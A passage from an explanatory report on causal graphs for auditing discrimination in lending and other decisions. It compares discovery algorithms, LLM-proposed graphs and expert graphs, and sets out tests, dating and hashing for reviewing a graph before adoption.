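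LD3 assumes faithfulness and requires that the decision have no effects among the recorded variables, which is easy to ensure by leaving out anything that happened after the decision. The data must also include every parent of the decision, but other variables can be hidden without harm. In one simulation with a true direct effect of 1.25, hiding a common cause that was not a parent of the decision left the estimate at 1.25, while hiding one that was a parent raised it to 1.70. The lender's secret use of inherited wealth would therefore mislead LD3, as it does PC.

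This assumption is safest when a lender's software has a known list of inputs, but the lender then hardly needs an algorithm to find the parents. An algorithm would be more useful to an outside auditor who has the inputs but not the formula. When people make the decisions, nobody can be sure that the records contain everything those people noticed.

Maasch and colleagues also estimate the size of the direct effect. For each combination m of the mediators that are parents, they calculate how much the decision would change if someone switched the protected attribute, and then average the results:

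Σ_m ( E[D | do(S = 1), do(M = m)] − E[D | do(S = 0), do(M = m)] ) × P(m)

A value other than zero indicates a direct effect. Zero is less conclusive, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

One test of LD3 used COMPAS data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. The average risk score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 5.4 for Black defendants and 3.7 for white defendants. LD3 found an arrow from race to the score and estimated a direct effect of about 0.7 points. The company that makes COMPAS says juvenile offences influence the score, and LD3 detected this influence but PC did not. The company says the score also depends on other factors, so part of the apparent effect of race may come from factors missing from the data.

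For actual reoffending within two years, the answer depended on the algorithm and on the significance threshold, which sets how strong a relation must be to count. Maasch and colleagues compared LD3 with PC and with LDECC, another algorithm that learns only part of a graph. These are the estimated direct effects of race, in percentage points:

| Threshold | LD3 | PC | LDECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.3, no arrow | 5.8, arrow | 1.2, no arrow |
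| 0.01 | 0.7, arrow | 5.9, arrow | 0.6, arrow |
| 0.05 | 0.5, arrow | 0.4, arrow | 8.2, arrow |

Only the three estimates above 5 points were statistically significant. An auditor using PC could therefore report a clear direct effect of race at one threshold and none at another. LD3's estimates were stable, but its arrow still appeared and disappeared. Maasch and colleagues cite *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, an earlier paper by Binkytė and others, as showing that learned graphs can lead to conflicting conclusions about fairness.

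LD3 also found an arrow from sex to receiving a liver transplant in American records of 21,101 patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. The parents it identified included medical urgency score, age and region, all of which the allocation policy uses. They also included ethnicity, education and payment method, which Maasch and colleagues think deserve investigation. PC omitted several known criteria and drew arrows from weight to sex and from education to height.

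In July 2023, the transplant system added female sex to the formula for the urgency score, to rank patients more accurately by medical need. An algorithm run on later data could find an arrow from sex to the score, but its output would not show whether the arrow was a deliberate correction or discrimination.

### Algorithms against an expert's graph

The true graph is usually unknown for real data, so researchers sometimes compare algorithms with a graph drawn by an expert. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, using the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They worked with one expert and the medical literature to draw a graph of 13 variables with 27 connections, then ran four algorithms. One of these, ICA-LiNGAM, assumes that effects are linear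 and that random variation does not follow a bell curve, which lets it direct arrows that PC cannot.

| Algorithm | Expert's connections found, out of 27 | Other connections drawn |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |

Nagesh and colleagues ignored the direction of the arrows, so even these low scores overstate how closely the algorithms matched the expert's graph. But the expert's graph may contain mistakes, and it includes loops, which most of these algorithms cannot represent. A sample of 299 patients may also be too small to detect many real but weak connections. The comparison therefore measures disagreement with one expert more reliably than it measures the algorithms' error.

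The disagreement affected the fairness analysis. With the expert's graph, the estimated effects of gender on death were −6.9 percentage points (direct) and −4.5 points (indirect). With FCI's graph, they were +3.2 and +5.0 points. Neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero, and the estimates from the expert's graph were especially uncertain, with standard deviations above 39 points. The changes of sign are therefore weak evidence that the graphs imply opposite effects.

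The graphs differed more clearly in which variables were mediators. In both, gender affected death through ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Every other mediator in the expert's graph was a source of spurious association in FCI's. On a loan graph, that kind of change could make a mediator look like a neutral variable.

### Arrows proposed by language models

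Like experts, and unlike PC, language models can propose arrows from the names and descriptions of variables, without seeing any data. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) combines a language model's proposals with statistics from the data. Its program chooses a pair of variables, queries a language model on whether one causes the other, and adds the arrow if the answer is yes and no loop results. It prioritizes pairs that are strongly related in the data, that get confident answers from the model, and that it has not yet queried.

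Zanna and Sano invented a graph for the 15 variables in *Adult* so that the correct answer would be known. They then generated data from it, adding errors and a hidden common cause. The graph had 28 arrows. Sex and race each had a direct path to income, and 25 indirect paths led to income from sex, race or age. The table gives averages over four generated datasets.

| Method | Arrows drawn | Share of drawn arrows that were correct | Direct paths drawn | Indirect paths drawn |
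|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 28 | 100% | 2 | 25 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 79% | 2 | 3 |
| Language model, asked about every pair | 69 | 33% | 3 | 222 |
| Language model, asked about one variable at a time | 64 | 33% | 3 | 44 |
| PC | 33 | 35% | 0 | 1 |
| GES | 44 | 37% | 0 | 45 |

Zanna and Sano's method found both direct paths and avoided the false one from age that simpler ways of asking a language model added. But it drew only about 3 indirect paths, so it missed at least 22 of the 25. The other methods' path counts include false paths, most obviously the count of 222. An auditor who used the best method here would correctly report direct discrimination but miss most of the ways sex, race and age affect income through other variables.

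The comparison also favoured the new method. Zanna and Sano tried 200 settings on each dataset and kept the one that best matched the true graph, which a real lender could not do without having that graph. They also chose arrows that researchers consider plausible, such as one from sex to education, so a language model trained on the same research has a good chance of predicting them.

A method can also draw a better graph overall while missing the one path that matters for fairness. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested this with a published graph of Alzheimer's disease. In that graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume:

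sex → brain volume → test score

The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, to propose arrows in three ways, with five runs each. The first was to ask about every pair of variables, and the second was to ask about the effects of one variable at a time. The third, the study's own method, was to request three whole graphs, have the model merge and edit them, and remove any loops.

Their method drew the most accurate graphs on average, but none of its five runs kept the path from sex to the test score through brain volume. Asking about pairs of variables kept that path in one of five runs, and asking about single variables kept it in two. The researchers then used each graph to estimate the effect of sex on the score from data on 100 simulated patients. In 12 of the 15 runs, they reached the wrong conclusion, usually that sex had no effect.

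The new method's records show where the path disappeared. Every graph that the model first proposed had at least one arrow from sex, and four of the five merged graphs kept one. When instructed to remove weakly justified arrows, the model deleted every arrow from sex in three of those four graphs. This step improved overall accuracy. A newer model might keep more of the right arrows, but an auditor would still have to check the particular path, because one missing arrow out of 19 hardly changes the overall score.

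The PC algorithm found no path from sex to the test score. GES found the true path and gave the right conclusion, but partly by luck, because it drew nine paths from sex to the score and their errors cancelled out.

### Whether the models already knew the answers

A language model may do well on a published graph only because the graph was in its training data. Researchers have used the same few graphs for decades, including *Child*, a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborns. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for new benchmarks. Nagesh and colleagues took their Alzheimer's data from that paper because the Alzheimer's graph is less likely to have been in the models' training data.

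The evidence on memorisation is mixed. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) compared a new method with an older one that relies on the language model's prior knowledge. The gap between them was small on *Child* but much larger on a dataset the researchers built from records of online users. One would expect this if the model had been trained on *Child*, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

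*DMCD* (2026) tested directly whether its language model had memorised the test graphs. The researchers asked the model to complete distinctive sentences from the papers that had published the graphs, and to identify the source paper from descriptions of the variables. These tests and further experiments produced no evidence of memorisation. However, a model may have learned which arrows a graph contains even if it cannot name the paper that published it.

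For discrimination graphs, the larger risk is that a language model repeats common assumptions. Zanna and Sano warn that its answers may reflect stereotypes. Even sound assumptions are about people in general. A language model may contain a lot of information about why women earn less, and could usefully suggest the arrow from sex to income for experts to check, but it can't determine from the variable names whether a particular lender penalises Riverside.

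## Reviewing a graph before it is adopted

A proposed graph may come from experts, an algorithm or both, and an institution needs a way to find its mistakes before relying on it. Researchers have developed most of the necessary checks separately. A sensible order settles the facts before the labels:

1. Test the independencies that the graph implies.
2. Find out whether its arrows survive a change of sample or algorithm.
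3. Calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the results.
4. Let experts veto arrows they know to be impossible.
5. Have a lawyer approve the label on each variable.
6. Adopt a dated version, and list the events that require another review.

### Equal approval at equal income

Data can contradict a causal graph only where the graph leaves out an arrow. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no testable implications, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists a graph's testable implications, notes that graphs with fewer arrows generally have more such implications. An institution could therefore add arrows to protect a bad graph from criticism, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind each arrow.

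In the second loan town, the one with the Eastside penalty, the policy graph permits income and forbids neighbourhood:

S → M, S → N, M → D, M → R

Five variables make ten pairs, and six of those pairs have no arrow between them. Each of the six implies an independence. One is D ⊥ S | M, which means that men and women with the same income should have the same approval rate. The lender's decisions contradict it:

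| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Low income | 26% | 20% | 6 points |

The 20-point penalty for living in Eastside lowers the men's average score by 4 points and the women's by 10, at either income level, because more of the women live there.

A reviewer needs a fairly large sample to detect a gap of this size. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap among high earners, with the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

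n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.06² ≈ 855

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Only 40% of the women have high incomes, so the reviewer would need about 2,140 women to find 855 high earners. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, this test would have about a 55% chance of detecting the gap. Combining the two income levels in one test would raise that chance to about 86%.

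If the records include neighbourhood, the reviewer can run a much easier test. The policy graph also implies D ⊥ N | M, but the lender approves 60% of high earners in Eastside and 80% of those elsewhere. About 80 people in each group are enough to detect that gap. The comparison by sex is still useful when the reviewer doesn't know which variable is causing the problem, or when the lender won't share that variable.

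### A missing arrow or a breach

The meaning of the failed test depends on the graph's purpose. If the lender offered the graph as a description of how it makes decisions, the graph is wrong, and the reviewer should look for the missing arrow. Among people with the same income and neighbourhood, the lender approves men and women at equal rates, so there is no sign of an arrow from sex to the decision. The missing arrow is therefore the one from neighbourhood to the decision (N → D).

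If the graph states the rule, the same result is evidence of a breach. The graph can stay as it is, and the lender has to change its formula. Adding N → D to the policy graph would make the test pass, but only by permitting the conduct the rule was meant to stop.

This applies only to arrows into the decision, since the rest of a policy graph is a description too. For example, the town's policy graph has no arrow between income and neighbourhood. If the two turned out to be related among people of the same sex, the graph would be factually wrong, but nobody would have broken a rule.

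A gap between men and women with equal incomes doesn't prove a breach either. Inherited wealth can create such a gap, even though sex doesn't affect inherited wealth and the rule would let a lender consider it. Grouping exact incomes into "high" and "low" can also create one, so the reviewer should compare people using the same income figures the lender used.

### How many failures to tolerate

Six tests at the 5% level have up to a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the graph is correct. A sparse graph of a lender's 300 inputs could imply more than 40,000 independencies, and about 2,000 of them would fail their tests by chance.

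Even graphs treated as correct can fail more independence tests than the 5% expected by chance. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) examined three such graphs, which described signals between proteins in human immune cells, the fuel consumption of cars, and delays in a cloud computing service. The data contradicted 8%, 50% and 22% of the implied independencies, respectively. Hidden causes can produce such failures, and so can the tests themselves, because no general-purpose test of conditional independence keeps its error rate at 5% for every kind of data.

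Eulig and colleagues therefore compare a graph with shuffled versions of itself. They keep the pattern of arrows, reassign the variables' names at random, and count how many independencies fail for each shuffled graph. If no more than 5% of the shuffled graphs do as well as the original, the original passes, and they call it corroborated but not verified. All three graphs passed. On the same data, the test rejected graphs from simulated experts who knew the arrows among only 80% of the variables and guessed the rest.

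This test is not useful for a very small graph. The names in S → M → D can be arranged in six orders, and two of them imply the same independence, so a third of the shuffled graphs always do as well as the original. The town's policy graph is large enough, because only 2 of its 120 shuffles leave it unchanged.

But passing this test is not enough for a rule against discrimination. The town's policy graph implies ten independencies, counted as Eulig and colleagues count them. With enough data, three of them fail, all because of the Eastside penalty. Each of the 118 shuffles that change the graph fails at least four. The policy graph would therefore pass easily, with a p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%, although it lacks an arrow that is clearly present in the lender's decisions. The comparison is a reasonable way to screen a large graph for serious errors, but a reviewer should still test every missing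 arrow into the decision separately.

A graph learned by PC also has to be checked with new tests, because PC builds the graph from independence tests and the graph will naturally agree with their results. Eulig and colleagues point out that an independence counts as evidence for the graph only if the algorithm did not use it and it does not follow from those the algorithm did use.

### One unusual day

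A single abnormal event can sometimes test a causal graph better than years of ordinary records. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) presents tests that can reject a graph from one such event.

Suppose a software fault records everyone who applies on one day as living in Eastside. According to the policy graph, approvals should be normal for that day's applicants. Instead they fall to a level that applicants with those incomes would produce on only one day in a thousand. One of the tests takes the most surprising of the four variables other than neighbourhood and allows for the fact that there were four to choose from:

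p = 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴ ≈ 0.004

The reviewer can reject the graph as a description of the lender only if they picked the day because of the fault. Searching the records for a day with unusually few approvals and then testing that day would produce false alarms.

This calculation requires knowing how approvals normally depend on income. Orchard and colleagues also have versions that require knowing only how rare each value is overall, because weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Those versions assume that the true graph has at most one route between any two variables. That assumption is false in the loan town, where sex influences the decision through both income and neighbourhood.

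### Other samples and other algorithms

If experts or an algorithm relied on data for an arrow, a reviewer should check that the arrow doesn't depend on a few unusual records. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, draw many new samples from the same dataset, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. They run a discovery algorithm on each sample and list every graph that fits its output. If an arrow appears in a share p of all the graphs, its uncertainty is

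H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An arrow's entropy is 0 if it always or never appears, 0.47 if it appears 90% of the time, and 1 if it appears half the time. Valério and colleagues average the entropy over all the arrows. In a simulation with a protected attribute and two other variables, the average was 0.77 without any expert knowledge. It fell to 0.37 when they added the constraint that neither variable could cause the attribute. They also calculate a model's fairness under every graph and report the range instead of a single number.

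Resampling cannot reveal a mistake that affects every sample, such as a false arrow due to a hidden cause. Trying other algorithms may help, because they make different assumptions. Zanna and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI on the same variables from *Adult* and looked for directed paths from sex, race, age and marital status to salary.

| Algorithm | Paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex, and indirect paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours |
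| GES | A direct arrow from sex, but no path from race |
| FCI | Only a path from marital status, with most other directions unsettled |

An analyst who used GES alone could report that race has no effect on salary, even though the analysis showed only that one algorithm found no path from race to salary among the recorded variables. Zanna and colleagues want managers and regulators to see the narrower statement. Their Causal Card has six entries: the claim and the decision it concerns, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, whether the finding changes between reasonable alternatives, the status of the claim, and what the institution will do about it. The status is *stable*, *assumption-sensitive* or *unresolved*. It applies to a single claim rather than the whole graph, since the same graph may be reliable about sex and unreliable about race.

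Their own example doesn't quite follow that advice. It gives all the paths to salary the same status, "assumption-sensitive / unresolved", because no path appeared in all three graphs. But the PC and GES graphs both include the arrow from sex, and the FCI graph, which allows for hidden common causes, is consistent with it. A more informative card would record that the arrow from sex depends on assuming there are no hidden common causes, and would treat race separately.

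Zanna and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for the three statuses and have not tested the cards on auditors or managers. They also leave open which graphs are plausible enough to compare, so an institution could make almost any claim look unresolved by including a graph from a bad algorithm.

Two graphs can include the same path but give different estimates of its importance. In the heart-failure study by Nagesh and colleagues, the path from gender to death through ejection fraction contributed an estimated 3.6 percentage points under the expert's graph and 2.4 under the graph learned by FCI.

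### Fairness practices under equivalent graphs

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used six datasets to test whether eight ordinary precautions, such as deleting the column for sex, work whichever graph is right. For each dataset, they ran discovery algorithms and listed the graphs in the resulting equivalence classes. They then estimated the strength of every arrow, generated artificial data from each graph, and searched for two graphs under which the same practice had opposite effects.

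For *Adult*, they report that dropping gender reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men by 0.13 under one graph and increased it by 0.09 under another. Their results table has different figures for this dataset, but the direction of the effect still changes between graphs for two of the three model types. They also tested two methods that adjust a model's predictions after training. One was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and the other in 2.

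These results are better evidence that fairness practices are sensitive to modest changes in the data than that the direction of arrows matters. Equivalent graphs can reproduce exactly the same data, and a model trained without gender depends only on the data. The artificial datasets must therefore have differed for a reason other than arrow direction, most likely the simple equations and varying strengths that Monjezi and colleagues attached to the arrows. In some of their comparisons, the two graphs had identical arrows and differed only in strength. A lender still has good reason to try a precaution on several versions of its data before relying on it.

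### Leaving some directions open

Reviewers don't have to settle the direction of every edge in the graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* showed that counterfactual fairness is as achievable when only some of the directions are known as when all of them are, provided that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute.

For example, suppose an algorithm has found an arrow from sex to income and a line of unknown direction between income and savings. If there is no line between sex and savings, an arrow from savings to income would make income a collider, which the algorithm would have detected. The arrow must then run from income to savings, so sex affects savings through income. If there is a line between sex and savings, it must be an arrow from sex to savings, because no other variable causes sex. Savings are an effect of sex in both cases, so the reviewer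 can rule out treating them as neutral without knowing the direction of the line between income and savings.

*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* counts a prediction as fair if it uses only permitted variables and variables that the protected attribute does not affect, much as the rule on parents requires. Leaving out all other variables can make predictions much less accurate, so the paper also proposes training on every variable with a penalty for unfairness, as the cluster method described earlier does. The penalty can be calculated only if the undirected lines leave a single possible answer. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no selection, so it is a poor fit for records that cover only accepted borrowers. A lender bound by the rule on parents could use the simpler method but not the penalty, which lets forbidden variables into the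 model.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

After these tests, a lender may still object that something missing from the records explains the gap. The reviewer can ask how large that something would have to be. If a hidden factor has the same effect on everyone's chance of approval, the gap it creates between men and women with the same income is

effect on approval × difference in how common the factor is among men and women

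A factor that changes approval by 10 points would have to be 60 points more common in one sex than in the other to explain the town's six-point gap. A factor that changes approval by 20 points would need a difference of 30 points, which is exactly the case for the Eastside penalty. Someone who knows the local loan market can judge whether any other factor is likely to differ that much between the sexes. If software makes the decisions, the reviewer should just ask for its list of inputs.

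Kareem and Çeliktaş added a simulated hidden cause to artificial credit data at four strengths and re-estimated the share of predictions that discrimination changed. Even at the greatest strength, the lower end of the estimate was about 21%, well above their limit of 5%. This makes the finding more credible, but they tested only a single yes-or-no hidden cause of limited strength.

### Vetoes and legal approval

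Experts can rule out some arrows regardless of the data. In one of the graphs that Monjezi and colleagues considered for *Adult*, occupation affects gender. They argue that occupations shape how society perceives gender, but an expert should veto the arrow if the column records sex at birth. Each veto needs a written reason, because a mistaken veto can do serious damage.

Experiments by Valério and colleagues show how the damage from a wrong veto might go unnoticed. When they forbade the arrow from the protected attribute to one of the two variables, the average uncertainty rose to 0.83, which should make a reviewer suspicious. When they forbade the arrow to the other variable, the measured unfairness fell and the model's results varied less from graph to graph than before the veto, which can make the model look fairer and the audit more certain.

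Once the arrows are settled, a lawyer can approve the labels. The lawyer should record the law, the place and the date with the approval, because the same variable can need different labels in different places. Neighbourhood, for example, needs different labels under Regulation B and under state disparate impact rules. The lawyer should also record any fact a label depends on, such as the finding that income predicts repayment.

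Zanna and colleagues separate this step from the technical analysis. An institution may go ahead even though a causal claim is uncertain, but its decision does not make the claim more certain. A failure to find discrimination under one graph also should not be reported as a finding that the system is fair.

### A graph attached to every decision

Kareem and Çeliktaş's framework for auditing credit decisions is the most complete proposal for holding an institution to its graph. It addresses a weakness of audits: a lender accused of discrimination can claim afterwards that its model relied on education or some other acceptable variable. The framework has the lender publish its graph before using the model and label each path as permitted or forbidden.

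Two experts drew the graph by independently proposing the parents of the outcome and labelling each arrow. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.81 for the arrows and 0.74 for the labels. Kareem and Çeliktaş do not report how many arrows the experts considered, so these figures could be based on very few judgements. Disagreements were settled by consulting supervisory guidance and a technical paper by Plečko and Bareinboim. The guidance is a proper source for labels, but the paper is not, because it explains how to represent the law on a graph and has no authority over what the law permits.

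Every decision then produces a signed record containing the applicant's data, the prediction, the contribution of each path, an explanation for the applicant, the policy version and a *hash* of the graph. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. If the lender later alters the graph, its new hash will not match the one in the old records. The system also links batches of records in a chain, so an auditor can check any one of 10,000 records with about three further hashes. A prototype produced about 4,100 records a second.

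The hash proves which graph the lender committed to, but not that the graph was correct. The framework also assumes that the lender creates its records honestly.

To measure discrimination, Kareem and Çeliktaş define a *Causal Harm Rate*, the share of applicants whose predicted decision would change if their protected attribute changed along forbidden paths only. In the second loan town, switching everyone's sex would move at least 30% of applicants into or out of Eastside, and the penalty would change the decision for a fifth of those who moved. If exactly 30% moved, the harm rate would be 6%. Unlike the rule on parents, the framework allows a tolerance. It treats only harm rates above 5% as violations, so a lender with a rate of 4% would pass even though it used a forbidden variable.

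Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 artificial applicants, whose overall characteristics they matched to statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. They created four versions of the data:

| Version | Harm rate | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gender effect | 0.012 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Effect through permitted variables | 0.000 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Direct penalty for women | 0.430 | 45.0% | 16.3% |
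| Penalty for a "proxy", being over 55 | 0.386 | 30.6% | 20.9% |

They then left the forbidden arrow from gender to the outcome out of the graph and recalculated the harm rate for the direct penalty. It fell from 0.430 to 0.012, the same as in the version without a gender effect. Adding an arrow that did not belong in the graph raised the rate only slightly, from 0.430 to 0.445.

The harm rate can detect discrimination only along arrows in the graph, so a lender could hide discrimination by leaving out the relevant arrow. A harm rate calculated on a policy graph would always be zero, because that graph has no forbidden arrows into the decision. The harm rate should therefore be calculated on a descriptive graph that has already passed the independence tests. The review should also make it easier for experts to add an arrow into the decision than to remove one. Any one expert could propose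 an arrow from sex for testing, but removing it would require data or the lender's code.

The other results are weaker. The first two versions have identical approval rates because the same equations generate both. In those equations, gender affects both credit score and debt-to-income ratio, even though one version is described as having no gender effect. The comparison therefore does not show that the measure can distinguish between two mechanisms.

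The "proxy" version has a more serious problem. The simulation draws each applicant's age independently of gender, so applicants over 55 are no more or less likely to be women. Changing an applicant's gender would not change their age, so by the paper's definition the harm rate along that path should be zero. The reported 0.386 must be measuring something else, perhaps discrimination by age. A proper test would use a variable that differs between women and men, as neighbourhood does in the loan towns.

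Even the figure of 0.430 is hard to explain, because the whole gap in approval between men and women in that version is 28.7 points, and part of it should come from permitted variables. The direct penalty could change 43% of decisions only if many of the changes went in the opposite direction to the penalty. On the real German credit data, the estimated harm rate was 0.204, while the gap in approval rates was 0.087. Nobody knows the true graph for those data, so the larger number isn't necessarily more accurate.

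### Dates and renewal

A graph needs a date as well as a hash, because someone who already knows the results can draw a graph to fit them. In the medical journals that Deng and Du reviewed, only 26 of 72 graphs came with a statement that the researchers had drawn them at the design stage. In 39 cases, the researchers also adjusted for different variables from those the graph implied, and seven analyses adjusted for variables that were not in the graph. A reviewer should therefore compare the adopted graph with the inputs that the lender's model uses, both at adoption and whenever the model changes.

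Kareem and Çeliktaş leave periodic review of the graph to future work. The Policy Card described earlier has a fixed schedule, but not every change affects the same part of a graph:

| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| The lender adds or redefines an input | Its arrows, its label and every test that involves it |
| A statute, regulation or court ruling changes | The labels |
| The town's housing co-operative starts admitting men | The arrow from sex to neighbourhood |
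| An independence that used to hold now fails | The lender's formula first, then the graph |
| A year passes | The whole graph |

The change to Regulation B on 21 July 2026 was an event of the second type. It altered the federal label on neighbourhood but none of the arrows in the town's graph.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A lender that tests one independence every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Lowering the threshold to 0.4% for each test reduces that chance to about 5%, but real changes then take longer to detect.

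### Fitting the data and the law

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes requiring institutional approval for any change to a graph's structure when a language model helps to decide, for example, who is eligible for a state benefit. The language model would only extract facts from the applicant's file. The reasoning would follow the graph, which officials and experts would specify in advance, with probabilities attached. Changes would need approval because adding or removing a condition for a benefit is a policy decision.

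Leonelli argues that such a graph must be both consistent with the data and legitimate under the law or policy it represents. An algorithm trained on past refusals learns how officials behaved, including any mistakes they made in applying the statute. A mistake in the graph can also be hard to notice, because every step of the reasoning follows from the graph and the record looks sound. The record may then carry more authority than an unexplained answer would.

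If a lender is breaking the rule, no single graph can both fit its decisions and follow the law, because a graph that fits the decisions must include the forbidden arrow. Using two graphs solves that part of the problem, because the reviewer can check a descriptive graph against the data and a policy graph against the law.

The two checks still depend on each other. In a state with a disparate impact rule, a lender may use income because it helps predict repayment and no alternative works as well with less harm. If lenders gained access to reliable records of rent payments, income might no longer be justified, even though no statute had changed and no arrow in the graph was wrong. Leonelli observes that research on learning graphs, consulting experts and criticising models has not yet formalised the requirement of legitimacy so that a method could check it. Reviewers can test a graph against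 data and ask a lawyer to approve its labels, but no method yet certifies that the graph satisfies both requirements.
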